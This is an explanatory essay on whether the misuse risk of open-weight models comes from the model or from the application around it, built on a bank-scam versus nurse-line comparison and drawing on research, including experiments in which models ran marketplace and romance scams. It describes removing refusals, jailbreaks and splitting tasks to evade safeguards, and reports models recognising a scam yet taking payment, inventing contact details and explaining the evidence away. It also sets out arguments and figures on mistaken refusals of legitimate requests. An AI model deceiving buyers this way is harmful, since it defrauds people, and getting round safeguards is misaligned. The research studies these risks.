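# Whether the misuse risk of open-weight models depends on the model or on the application built around it

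## One model, two telephone services

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone can download. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own computers and change it without asking the company that trained it. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released models this way, and people use them for purposes ranging from medical assistance to crime. Whether the risk of misuse comes mostly from the model or from the application built around it matters for policy. It makes more sense to regulate the companies that train and release models if most of the risk comes from the model, and the people who build and run applications if most of it comes from the application.

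In a thought experiment, two organisations download the same open-weight language model. One uses it to phone people, pose as their bank and steal their savings. The other uses it to answer calls from people who describe their symptoms and advise them whether to go to hospital, see a doctor or stay at home. The first service does almost nothing but harm and the second usually does good, although both use identical weights.

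Both services are plausible. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten models, several of them from open-weight families such as DeepSeek and Qwen, on running the same text-based marketplace scam. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* described a cybercrime-forum user who wanted AI for scam calls. Another user pointed them to software that removes a model's refusals. On the health side, *MAM-AI* (2026) presents an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a model from Gemma, Google's open-weight family, though a funding delay has so far kept it out of clinical use.

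### What the two organisations downloaded

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them. The program converts the incoming text into numbers and combines these with the weights through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases described as "open" contain only the weights, while the training data and much of the code stay private, so "open-weight" is a more accurate term than "open-source". Neither telephone service needs the missing pieces, because the weights are enough to run the model and to train it further.

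The developer produces the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Both services rely on what the model learned in the same pretraining, including how to converse fluently, how bank staff talk and what the usual signs of a dangerous fever are.

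Later, in refusal training, the developer rewards replies that decline requests it considers harmful. This training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so people who have the weights can also train the refusals away.

Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on new examples. The nurse line might fine-tune its copy on transcripts of well-handled calls, and the scam operation might fine-tune its copy to stop it refusing requests. The nurse line could also weaken its copy's safety training by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users did this, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

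The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "base model" both for the product of pretraining alone, before any refusal training, and for whatever model a developer makes available to others. Someone who hears that a scam ran on "the base model" could therefore conclude that the model had no refusal training, when it may have had a good deal. The second sense is the relevant one for the two telephone services. From here on, "underlying model" means the model on which a deployer builds an application, as its developer released it, including any safety training.

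The application layer is everything a deployer adds around the underlying model. In ChatGPT, for instance, it includes the chat interface, content filters and web access. When OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it published a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because the models would be used in many different systems. OpenAI also warned that some deployers would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products.

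### One call through each service

Suppose the scam operation calls a retired man about a fake problem with his account, while a mother calls the nurse line about a feverish child. The audio from both calls passes through much the same series of components.

| Part | Scam operation | Nurse-advice line | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone link | Dials people on a list | Answers people who ring in | Yes, in opposite directions |
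| Speech recognition | Turns the man's words into text | Turns the mother's words into text | Yes, apart from medical settings |
| Instructions | Pose as the bank and obtain a payment | Ask about symptoms and advise on urgency | No |
| Underlying model | Composes the next reply | Composes the next reply | Yes |
| Data | Names, numbers and personal details | Vetted medical content, directory of clinics | No |
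| Tools | A way to take the money | Appointment booking, transfer to a nurse | No |
| Synthetic voice | Speaks the reply | Speaks the reply | Yes, unless the scam clones a real person's voice |
| Records | Who paid and who might pay again | Call summary, log for later review | Similar software, different purpose |
| Human staff | People who close the deal and move the money | Nurses who take over the call | No |

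Suppliers sell the shared parts ready-made. Oracle demonstrates a healthcare voice assistant to its cloud customers in which one layer of software handles both incoming and outgoing calls. The assistant uses a single speech-to-speech model, where older designs have a separate speech recogniser, language model and speech synthesiser. This merges three rows of the table into one and probably gives the deployer fewer places to insert a check.

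Even a shared part can matter more to one service than to the other. AssemblyAI, which sells speech recognition, reports that its medical setting cuts missed medical terms by roughly 20%. The setting is mainly meant to prevent lost or substituted medicine names, and the company's example for a triage line is confusing metoprolol (a heart drug) with metronidazole (an antibiotic). The scam operation has little reason to pay for that setting.

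The two services start to differ in their instructions, which are ordinary sentences placed ahead of the conversation. At this point in the chain, a page of text may be the only difference. But the nurse line can also give the model much less control over the call. Healthdirect, the Australian public health-advice service, has set out plans for an assistant in which a separate triage engine guides the questions, a clinically checked library supplies the content, and the caller can switch to a nurse at any moment. *When AI picks up*, from Infermedica, the company behind that engine, shows the screen a nurse sees in such a handover, which summarises what the caller has already told the software. In a design like this, the underlying model generates the conversation but has less influence over the advice, whereas the scam service consists mostly of conversation.

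Scammers often use models for less than a fully automated call. OpenAI found that most requests from the scam operations it had removed from ChatGPT were for simple tasks such as translation. The more ambitious groups pasted in messages from their targets and asked for the next reply in the voice of an invented person. When a human criminal does the persuading and the model only translates, the choice of model presumably makes less difference to the harm.

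### The people around the call

The developer trained the model and decided to release it. A host stores the weights for download, as the website Hugging Face does, or runs the model for others on its own computers, as cloud companies do. The deployers, here the scam operation and the health organisation, build or run the applications. The user is the person the application serves, such as the caller on the nurse line. The retired man is a target and hardly a user in this sense, so the scam operation is both deployer and user.

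A company that holds several of these roles can do more about misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling frauds and to impersonate the police. OpenAI had trained the models and also ran the service, so it could investigate and disrupt the group's activity when WhatsApp passed on a lead. A developer that has given its weights away cannot see the calls and has no account to close.

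### Cause, prevention and responsibility

"Is it the model or the application?" runs together three questions, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

Take cause first. Write H(m, a) for the harm that follows when someone puts model m into application a. The two telephone services allow one comparison:

H(m, scam) − H(m, nurse line)

The model is the same in both terms, so the difference must come from the application layer and the people behind it. It is tempting to conclude that the model contributes nothing, but that does not follow. Two rectangles of equal height can differ in area only because they differ in width, and height still matters to the area of each. To find out what the model contributes to the scam, one has to keep the scam fixed and change the model:

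H(m₁, scam) − H(m₂, scam)

If one model refuses to take part in a scam and another continues the conversation until the victim pays, the choice of model matters a great deal to that scam. The thought experiment cannot settle whether models differ in this way because it uses only one model.

The harm of the automated call cannot be divided into a percentage due to the model and a percentage due to its instructions, because both are necessary. A rectangle's area likewise cannot be divided between its width and its height. If the model reliably refuses, the harm is close to zero whatever the instructions are, and without instructions the model calls nobody.

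Prevention concerns who could have stopped the harm, how, and how much effort or money it would have taken. The retired man's bank did nothing to cause the fraud, but it may be well placed to stop it by holding an unusual transfer for a day. The developer may be in the opposite position, because it supplied one component of the fraud but can do very little about any particular call once the weights are public.

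Responsibility concerns who should answer for the harm, through blame, compensation or punishment. It depends on what each party intended, what it could have foreseen and what the law required of it, so it does not follow automatically from either of the other answers. The scam operation is plainly responsible for the fraud, but it is much less clear whether anyone else shares that responsibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as unsettled who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. One difficulty, according to Casper and colleagues, is that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, frequently in different countries.

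When something goes wrong on the nurse line, the cause, the easiest prevention and the responsibility can also lie in different places. Suppose the speech recogniser transcribes "metoprolol" as "metronidazole", and the caller gets advice for the wrong drug. The cause is in the recogniser, which the model's developer never touched. The easiest prevention might be an instruction to repeat every medicine name back to the caller, which only the deployer can add. Responsibility might fall on the deployer, the supplier of the recogniser or a nurse who approved the summary, depending on what each had promised and had reason to check.

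### Misuse and accident

The thought experiment changes the deployer's aims along with the application. The scam is misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, while the nurse line's main danger is an accident, a harm that nobody intended. Some of the contrast that seems to come from the instructions and tools is therefore due to the people who chose them.

Accidents can be just as serious. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health, which is not open-weight, may fail to send some serious cases to emergency care. According to OpenAI, about 40 million people a day were using it within weeks of its release. The underlying model also affects the risk of this kind of harm. *MAM-AI* compared two Gemma models of the same size and rejected the more helpful one because it made confident errors about drugs and doses. In ratings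 by language models, the other was roughly twice as safe, but no clinician has yet reviewed the dangerous answers.

Misuse differs from accident most sharply in the deployer's attitude to safeguards. A health organisation wants its filters, logs and nurses to work, and has every reason to add another check if the developer recommends one, so OpenAI's advice to deployers of gpt-oss is useful to it. A scam operation has no reason to follow that advice, and as Casper and colleagues observe, anyone who runs the model themselves can trivially switch off a safeguard that is outside the model.

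The distinction is not always clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which separates misuse from malfunction in much the same way, acknowledges that a single risk can belong to both categories. A caller who tried to learn a lethal dose from an honest nurse line would be misusing a well-meant application.

A sham nurse line would be a fairer comparison with the honest one. It would ask the same questions about the same fevers and give sensible advice, but it would exist to collect identity and insurance details for later fraud. Nearly every row of the table would then read "yes". Both services could give the model identical instructions, and the text it received would give little sign of what its replies were for. The services would differ in what their deployers did with the records after the call.

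## The argument that a model cannot know how its output will be used

A safeguard that uses only the text a model receives could not reliably tell the honest nurse line from the sham one. *AI safety is not a model property* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) argues that much misuse presents the same problem, and concludes that developers cannot prevent misuse by working on the model alone, however good their methods become.

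Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails aimed at a particular person. But a phishing email may only mention an urgent project deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as ordinary work emails often do. The malicious part is in the attachment or on the web page, which the model never receives. The only way to ensure that a model never writes phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

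The argument has four steps:

1. Whether an output causes harm depends on the context in which someone uses it.
2. A person who wants to misuse a model can keep that context from it.
3. The model therefore lacks the information it would need to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.
4. Defences against misuse therefore belong mainly outside the model.

Attackers often get round refusal training with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to defeat it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard jailbreaks as potentially fixable, but the problem they describe, that a model cannot know how its output will be used, would remain even if refusal training worked perfectly. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise a news story accurately, and a propagandist could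 add the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument mainly to misuse. They think it holds less strongly for accidents, and they accept that studying models makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on wrong medical or legal advice. This fits the Zanzibar health assistant, whose developers found that two models doing the same job differed considerably in safety.

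### The electric motor

Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, made the argument with an analogy during the dispute over SB 1047, a Californian bill on the developers of large models. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to readers that cites Narayanan and Kapoor, Ng distinguishes technologies, which have many uses, from applications, which use a technology to meet a particular need. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender, a dialysis machine and a guided bomb are applications of it, so nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor.

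Ng argues that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use of their motors, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and the world would lose dialysis machines as well as guided bombs. In an article for TIME, Ng added that a pencil maker cannot guarantee that nobody will write something illegal.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not go this far. In their view, developers should morally bear some of the cost of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones, although the law has no tool to enforce this. So one can accept that safety depends on the application and still want the developer to pay for part of the damage.

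A language model also differs from a motor because it receives its instructions in words, which often describe the job. A developer can train a model to respond differently to "remind this patient about her appointment" and "pose as her bank". A motor turns the same way in a blender and in a bomb, and nothing it receives describes the machine around it. The analogy therefore fits the single email, whose text doesn't reveal its purpose, much better than it fits a fully automated scam.

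Ng also observes that there is no known defence against people who fine-tune the refusals out of an open model. This is a separate argument against relying on refusal training, since it would apply even if every request came with a full and truthful account of its purpose.

### Regulating use

A year before the dispute over the Californian bill, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, called on governments to regulate the use of models rather than their development. Howard points out that a model only turns some numbers into other numbers and has no effect on the world until someone connects it to a system that can act. He would hold people liable for harmful uses and require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. He would also require safety checks before some connections are made.

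Howard's distinctive argument is about power. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so the only sure way to prevent misuse of a model is to keep the public away from it and offer a restricted service instead. The few companies with the full model would then have an enormous advantage, and others would try to steal it or train their own. If safeguards in the model work badly, as Narayanan and Kapoor give reason to think, the obvious alternative is to keep the weights private, and Howard's argument is a reason to fear doing that.

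Models cannot cause harm without being used, and Howard infers from this that developing one cannot be harmful. That may be true of a company that trains a model and leaves it unused, but it does not settle whether the company should publish the weights, because publication changes what many other people can do.

Rules on use also affect some deployers more than others. Howard, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, suggests regulating the use of AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Such rules would cover the nurse line, but the telephone scam is already a crime, and a gang that ignores fraud law is unlikely to file a disclosure about its software. Regulating use in that case means catching the people who run the scam.

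### Harm that does not depend on context

Even some people who want to regulate developers accept that harm usually depends on context. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the main target of Howard's essay, proposed safety standards for the most capable models, but it accepts that whether a model's action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see during development. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) points out that most safety evaluations examine a model's replies to isolated prompts, and that the scores often fail to predict how safe a product will be when particular users use it for particular purposes.

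Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so they consider it important to train models to refuse requests for it. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised and reproduces is another exception.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed non-consensual intimate images as well, but corrected themselves after a reader objected. A model cannot determine whether the person pictured has consented, so, as with phishing, the only way to refuse every non-consensual request is to refuse all requests for intimate images. Many developers do ban nude images altogether, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider that tradeoff worthwhile, whereas a ban on writing emails would be hard to justify.

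The correction appears in a footnote, but it is important because it means a developer can sometimes have good reason to put a safeguard in the model even though the model cannot tell good requests from bad ones. The model's lack of context is therefore not enough to show that safeguards belong elsewhere, without also knowing how much harm mistaken refusals cause and how much correct ones prevent.

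### What a refusal rule costs

Suppose that a model receives 100,000 requests for persuasive call scripts. Charities, shops and clinics send 99,500 of them, and fraudsters send 500. The developer has trained the model to refuse suspicious requests, and it refuses 80% of the malicious ones and 5% of the rest. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 400 | 100 | 500 |
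| Legitimate requests | 4,975 | 94,525 | 99,500 |
| All requests | 5,375 | 94,625 | 100,000 |

The rule stops 400 malicious requests and misses 100. It also refuses 4,975 legitimate ones, which make up about 93% of all refusals. This happens even though a malicious request is 16 times as likely as a legitimate one to meet a refusal, because there are so few malicious requests to begin with. Write p for the malicious share of requests, t for the share of malicious requests that the model refuses and f for the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. Then:

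legitimate share of refusals = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + tp]

With p = 0.005, t = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the result is about 0.93. To lower it to 0.5 without catching fewer fraudsters, the developer would have to cut f to about 0.004.

Better training might achieve that if fraudsters' requests usually contained some clue, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many contain none. If the two groups send identical requests, any rule will refuse the same proportion of each, just as random refusal would. Then t equals f, and the legitimate share of refusals rises to 99.5%.

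*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a benchmark on which language models sometimes refused clearly safe prompts that touched on a sensitive topic. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that overly strict regulation could make models too cautious, and so less useful for education and research.

The rule could still be worth having despite the 93% figure. It refuses about 12 legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops, so it prevents more harm than it causes if a fraudster's script does more than about 12 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. That seems quite plausible when the script could cost a retired man his savings and the refusal means a charity has to spend half an hour writing. Many developers evidently think that refusing every request for nude images is justified on the same grounds.

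Suppose nine out of ten fraudsters who meet a refusal can get their scripts elsewhere. The rule then prevents only 40 scripts, while the number of mistaken refusals stays the same. For the rule to prevent more harm than it causes, each script would have to do more than 124 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. This question of marginal risk is especially pressing for open-weight models, because a fraudster can download a copy from which someone has already removed the refusals, while the charity that uses the model as released still gets the mistaken ones.

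### How much a criminal has to reveal

A criminal can withhold context from a model only if the model can do its part of the job without that context. A model can write a phishing email without any information about the attachment. It can also translate a message, as scam groups often asked ChatGPT to do, without being told what the translation is for.

A model that conducts an entire scam call has to be given far more context, so the claim that it lacks context is false in this case. Its instructions have to tell it which bank to impersonate and what to obtain. During the call it receives the victim's replies, including his doubts, and it has to answer when he asks why his bank needs a payment to a new account. After a few minutes, the text contains most of the evidence a police officer would want.

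The scam operation could try to disguise the job, for instance by presenting it as an exercise for bank staff. It could also divide the work so that no single request looks suspicious. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) reports that adversaries can split tasks among several models in this way, so that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to harm without producing a malicious output.

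If the gang divides the work so that the model sees only one sentence at a time, though, the model can't follow the conversation, and a person or another program has to keep track of what the victim has said. Automated scams appeal to criminals because they need few people, so a safeguard is useful if it forces the gang to put people back on the phones. In general, the more of the job a criminal hands to the model, the more the model's instructions and conversation reveal about how its output will be used.

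The model may still comply when all the evidence of misuse is in its context, so experiments with complete scams are more informative here than tests with single emails. The sham nurse line remains a hard case even when it is fully automated, because the theft happens after the call and leaves no trace in the conversation.

### When the model is the right place to act

Cullen O'Keefe, director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or in the setting where people use it. Choosing between them takes care, and O'Keefe thinks blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

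The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they do not consider it useless to align models or test them for weaknesses, and that defences must be "primarily" outside the model. The two sides still disagree about how often the model is a good place to guard against misuse.

"Safety is not a model property" can mean two things. One is that nobody can determine how safe a system is by examining the model alone, which is true of almost any component. The other is that changing the model will not make the system much safer, which does not follow from the first. A car's safety depends on the driver and the road, yet better brakes still prevent accidents. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, accepts only the first claim. Following the engineer Nancy Leveson, Singhal holds that safety belongs to a whole system, not to any one component, but grants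 that restricting one component, such as by denying a model access to dangerous tools, can lower the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest against measures that do not require the model to judge anyone's purpose. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes one such measure, removing dangerous material from the pretraining data. A model that has never learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomber, even if it never refuses a question. Hiding his purpose would not help the bomber, because the model lacks the knowledge no matter who asks or why. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise treats a model's lack of the necessary capability as a core argument that misuse is implausible, and turns to refusals and similar measures only for models that have the capability.

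Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. They describe alignment as often dependent on context and people's preferences, whereas capability control sets hard limits meant to hold even when someone tries to get around them. Developers can impose these limits through the training data, changes to the weights, or the system around a finished model, so the distinction between alignment and capability control does not correspond to the one between model and application.

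Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate part of this reply. They point out that most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about general biology, so to be sure that a model could not help, a developer would have to make it refuse all bioengineering questions. But a developer may reasonably settle for less than certainty. Removing a narrow body of knowledge could be worthwhile if it makes an attack harder and inconveniences only a few specialists, even though the model can still answer ordinary questions about cells.

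The telephone scam doesn't seem to require any such narrow body of knowledge. It depends on fluent conversation, a polite manner and some familiarity with how banks work. The nurse line also needs the first two, and an honest bank's telephone assistant needs all three. A developer who removed these abilities would also remove most of what makes a language model useful.

### Accounts and identity checks

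If the problem is missing context, a company that runs a model for others can also supply it by looking at everything an account has done. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than building safety into the model, because an account may have made hundreds of requests and human analysts can take their time. They may also be able to use an actual attack as evidence of what the earlier requests were for.

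Suppose, in the invented example, that each account sends 50 of the 100,000 requests, so that 10 accounts belong to fraudsters and 1,990 to legitimate users. The host uses the same imperfect rule, but only counts suspicious requests and refuses none. On average, the rule will flag 40 of the 50 requests from a fraudster's account and two or three from a legitimate one. If the errors were independent, the host could separate the two groups almost perfectly by investigating every account with more than 20 flags.

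In practice, errors are not independent. A debt-advice charity that often writes about missed payments and bank details might have most of its requests wrongly flagged, so the host would still need a person to review an account before closing it. A fraudster could also spread the requests over many accounts. By the time 20 requests have raised suspicion, some of the scripts may already be in use.

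Checking who the user is can provide context earlier. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) observes that most safety systems infer a user's circumstances from the request itself, where the user can lie. Anyone can claim to work in a virology laboratory, but it is harder to obtain an email address from the laboratory and confirmation from its authorised representative. Wybitul suggests requiring both for high-risk material.

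Under this proposal, a classifier would sort the model's output into risk categories, and the system would check whether the user had the credentials for that category. Everyday questions would need no verification. If an unverified user asked for advanced bioengineering, the system would refuse and explain which credentials were missing. It would answer borderline requests but keep more detailed records for later review, and it would refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone. Wybitul leaves much of the design to future work and acknowledges problems with privacy, unequal access and inconvenience.

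The scheme suits virology better than call scripts. Wybitul's high-risk categories are advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, where many legitimate users belong to a recognised institution. Persuasive writing has no comparable institution. A host could still ask customers who want thousands of call scripts to prove that they represent a registered business, but a registered business can commit fraud, and a gang can register a business or steal an existing one's credentials. A customer's identity is therefore evidence of their purpose but not proof of it. Checking identity may help against fraud mainly by giving the police someone to look for.

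Account reviews and identity checks also require someone who controls access to the model. The company behind a hosted service does, as does a cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor would require every host of open or closed models to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They base this partly on the principle of the least-cost avoider, which places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. But a gang that runs downloaded weights on its own computers has no host to review its account or check its identity. Wybitul also sketches a version in which the classifier is part of the model, but that would not help, because the check on the user's credentials still happens outside the model and the gang would leave it out.

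### Which premises survive

The premise that harm depends on context holds, with narrow exceptions such as child sexual abuse material. A criminal can withhold that context from the model when asking for a single email, translation or script. But the criminal usually cannot withhold it when the model conducts a scam from beginning to end, unless the theft happens somewhere else, as it does with the sham nurse line.

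A model still cannot tell honest requests from dishonest ones when they have the same wording. This matters less than Narayanan and Kapoor assume, because a developer can sometimes have the model refuse a whole category of requests without blocking too many legitimate ones, or can leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Neither option helps much against a scam that uses only ordinary conversation.

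The conclusion that defences belong mainly outside the model is therefore convincing for phishing emails and call scripts, but too broad as a rule for all misuse. It also offers only limited reassurance about open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that releasing a model openly may make little difference to safety if the important defences are elsewhere. Yet they count the ability to monitor requests as a notable potential advantage of closed models, and a developer loses that ability when it publishes the weights. If a gang has its own copy, the remaining outside defences are mostly close to the victim, such as spam filters and a bank's checks on unusual payments. These can work well, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such defences place a great burden on the rest of society.

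## Running the same scam with different models

A model that runs a whole scam receives most of the evidence that it is running one, so it could in principle refuse. To test whether models do, researchers give each one the same instructions, tools and simulated victims, and compare how often the scam succeeds. The difference in success rates stands in for the difference in harm, H(m₁, scam) − H(m₂, scam). Two experiments from late 2026 found large differences between models.

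### Ability and willingness

A model can fail at a scam because it cannot do the job or because it will not. Ability is whether the model gets through all the steps when it tries, such as keeping its story consistent and answering the victim's doubts. Willingness is whether it tries at all when someone asks. The two combine in a simple way:

success rate = share of scams attempted × share of attempts that succeed

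Suppose one model attempts every scam but fails at four out of five, while another refuses four out of five and succeeds at the rest. Both have a success rate of 20%, but the risks are different. The first model is not much use to a criminal until its developer releases a better version. The second already has the ability, and if its weights are public, someone can train it to stop refusing.

Earlier studies concentrated on one or the other. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, measured ability. They bypassed the refusals of GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, and had it hold spoken conversations with a researcher who played a credulous victim. It succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts (36%), with rates for individual scams ranging from 20% to 60%. They checked on real websites, including a bank's, that the software had logged in or moved the money.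 For many of the scams, most failures came from transcription errors, such as a misheard password. The researchers did not test whether the software could persuade anyone, and they did not compare GPT-4o with other models.

A year later, *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) focused more on whether models would comply. Badhe's software wrote one side of a scam call over many turns, in scenarios such as a fake prize or a fake insurance check, and responded to simulated people. Badhe reported that the models' refusals and content filters were ineffective because the software divided or disguised the task. Since Badhe set out to defeat the safeguards, this result doesn't show how a model responds to a direct request, which is what the researchers used in the two 2026 experiments.

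### A romance scam with 19 models

In a romance scam, a criminal invents a person, wins the victim's affection online and then asks for money. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) investigated whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools) would run these scams more cheaply than workers in scam centres. They built an artificial online environment with a dating service, a social network and webmail. An agent completed the scam if it emailed its target a request for a bank transfer with the payment details.

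According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), 19 models each attempted the scam ten times. Of the 190 attempts, 21 (11%) reached the request for money, all of them using open-weight models.

The results depended on whether a model could run the scam and whether it would. Francis and colleagues found that very small models could not run it by themselves. The safety features of frontier models, the most capable available, held up, and these models generally stopped before the request for money. Moderately sized open models were the dangerous ones because some of them could run the scam and would do so.

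The 11% success rate is an average across 19 models, and some of them may have done much better. Each model made ten attempts, so the 21 successes must have come from at least three models. If they came from exactly three, those three completed the scam 70% of the time on average. A gang could try several models and keep the one that worked best, so the best model's success rate matters more to the risk than the average.

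Successful runs with open models cost about $0.20 each. EconoTimes also gives an average of about $0.30 per run. If that average covers all 190 runs, the experiment cost about $57, or less than $3 for each request for money, including the failures. Francis and colleagues estimate that running the scam with capable open models would cost over 90% less than using human labour. The $0.20 covers only the use of the model, so a gang would have other expenses, such as replacing banned dating-site accounts.

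The researchers programmed the simulated targets to comply so that they could watch each agent go through the full sequence. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent could and would take all the steps, but not whether anybody would believe the invented person. Cooperative targets probably made the agents look more capable than they would be against suspicious people. On the other hand, the researchers used the same set-up for every model and attempted no jailbreaks, whereas a determined gang would adjust its software until it worked.

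### A delivery fee with ten models

*I Do Intend to Deliver*, by Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure, used a much simpler fraud, in which a seller on an online marketplace offers free patio furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire gave ten models the same instructions to play the seller and ask for payment in advance. Squire didn't tell them the job was a scam or use a jailbreak.

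Each model had 30 conversations with each of four simulated buyers, who ranged from credulous to guarded, for a total of 120 conversations per model and 1,200 overall. The fee was $70, or half in advance if the buyer hesitated, and Squire counted a conversation as "paid" if the buyer sent any money before delivery. Sometimes the seller conceded, meaning it stayed in its role but agreed to take nothing until the furniture arrived, so an honest buyer would lose nothing.

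Software assigned these labels, and Squire checked them against human judgement. A coder who could not see the automated labels agreed with them on the outcome of 92 out of 100 conversations.

Squire chose the models to include both open and closed weights but does not label each one, though where a model ran is a good guide. Six ran at independent hosting companies, which can normally run a model only if its weights are published. The other four ran on their developers' own services or, for Anthropic's two Claude models, on Amazon's cloud service.

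| Model tested | Weights | Refused or warned | Conceded | Buyer left or no result | Paid | Paid, as share of conversations played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | 13 | 4 | 4 | 99 | 93% |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | 55 | 1 | 6 | 58 | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 1 | 2 | 13 | 104 | 87% |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 0 | 10 | 8 | 102 | 85% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Open | 0 | 1 | 27 | 92 | 77% |
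| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | Closed | 0 | 29 | 1 | 90 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Open | 0 | 12 | 19 | 89 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 0 | 41 | 1 | 78 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 7 | 88 | 0 | 25 | 22% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

In all, 737 conversations (61%) ended in payment, usually by the third turn. The last column leaves out conversations in which the model refused the job or dropped its role to warn the buyer. Among the rest, the share that ended in payment ranged from 22% for Opus to 93% for Kimi. Grok refused the job in all 120 of its conversations, 110 times in its first message.

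The formula for the success rate fits Muse well. Muse played the seller in 54% of its conversations and took money in 89% of those, or 48% overall. The formula is harder to fit to Opus, which played the seller in 94% of its conversations but took money in only 22% of those, even though it is able to sell garden furniture. In half of its 88 concessions, Opus openly declined the script and wrote the buyer an honest offer instead. A model can therefore accept a job and still refuse to do the harmful part of it.

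Squire concludes that refusal rates alone misstate safety. Buyers paid GPT 90 times and Opus 25 times. But Opus refused 3 times, and GPT and Sonnet never did, so a test that counted only refusals would rate the three about equally safe.

The buyer also mattered. The three easier buyers paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations that the models played, and the guarded one paid in 21%. The guarded buyer wanted some sign of a real, traceable person, such as a full name or a telephone number. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM often made up such details. Kimi invented a telephone number in 16 of these conversations and got paid in all 16. Sonnet, GPT and Opus almost always agreed to payment on delivery instead, while Nemotron mostly kept to its terms until the buyer gave up.

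### When the model recognises the scam

Squire also searched the sellers' messages, and their written reasoning where the host made it readable, for signs that they had recognised a possible scam, and found such signs in 472 conversations. Of these, the seller refused or warned the buyer in 194 and conceded in 136, and the buyer paid in 133.

Sonnet accounts for nearly half of those 133 payments. It recognised the scam in 105 conversations and still took the money in 65 of them. In one, it reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture or van. Kimi and DeepSeek sometimes reasoned that the exchange was only roleplay. In Squire's reading, the models considered whether they were being honest but neglected the risk to the buyer.

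This weakens the hope that a model will refuse once its context contains enough evidence of misuse. Recognition did make a difference. Buyers paid in 48% of the played conversations where the seller had recognised the scam, and in 85% of those where its readable reasoning showed no sign of recognition. But the models often missed or explained away the evidence, which was available in every conversation. Longer reasoning does not seem to fix this. Squire ran another 40 conversations with GPT set to reason for longer, and GPT took money from all 30 easier buyers and none of the ten guarded ones, much as before.

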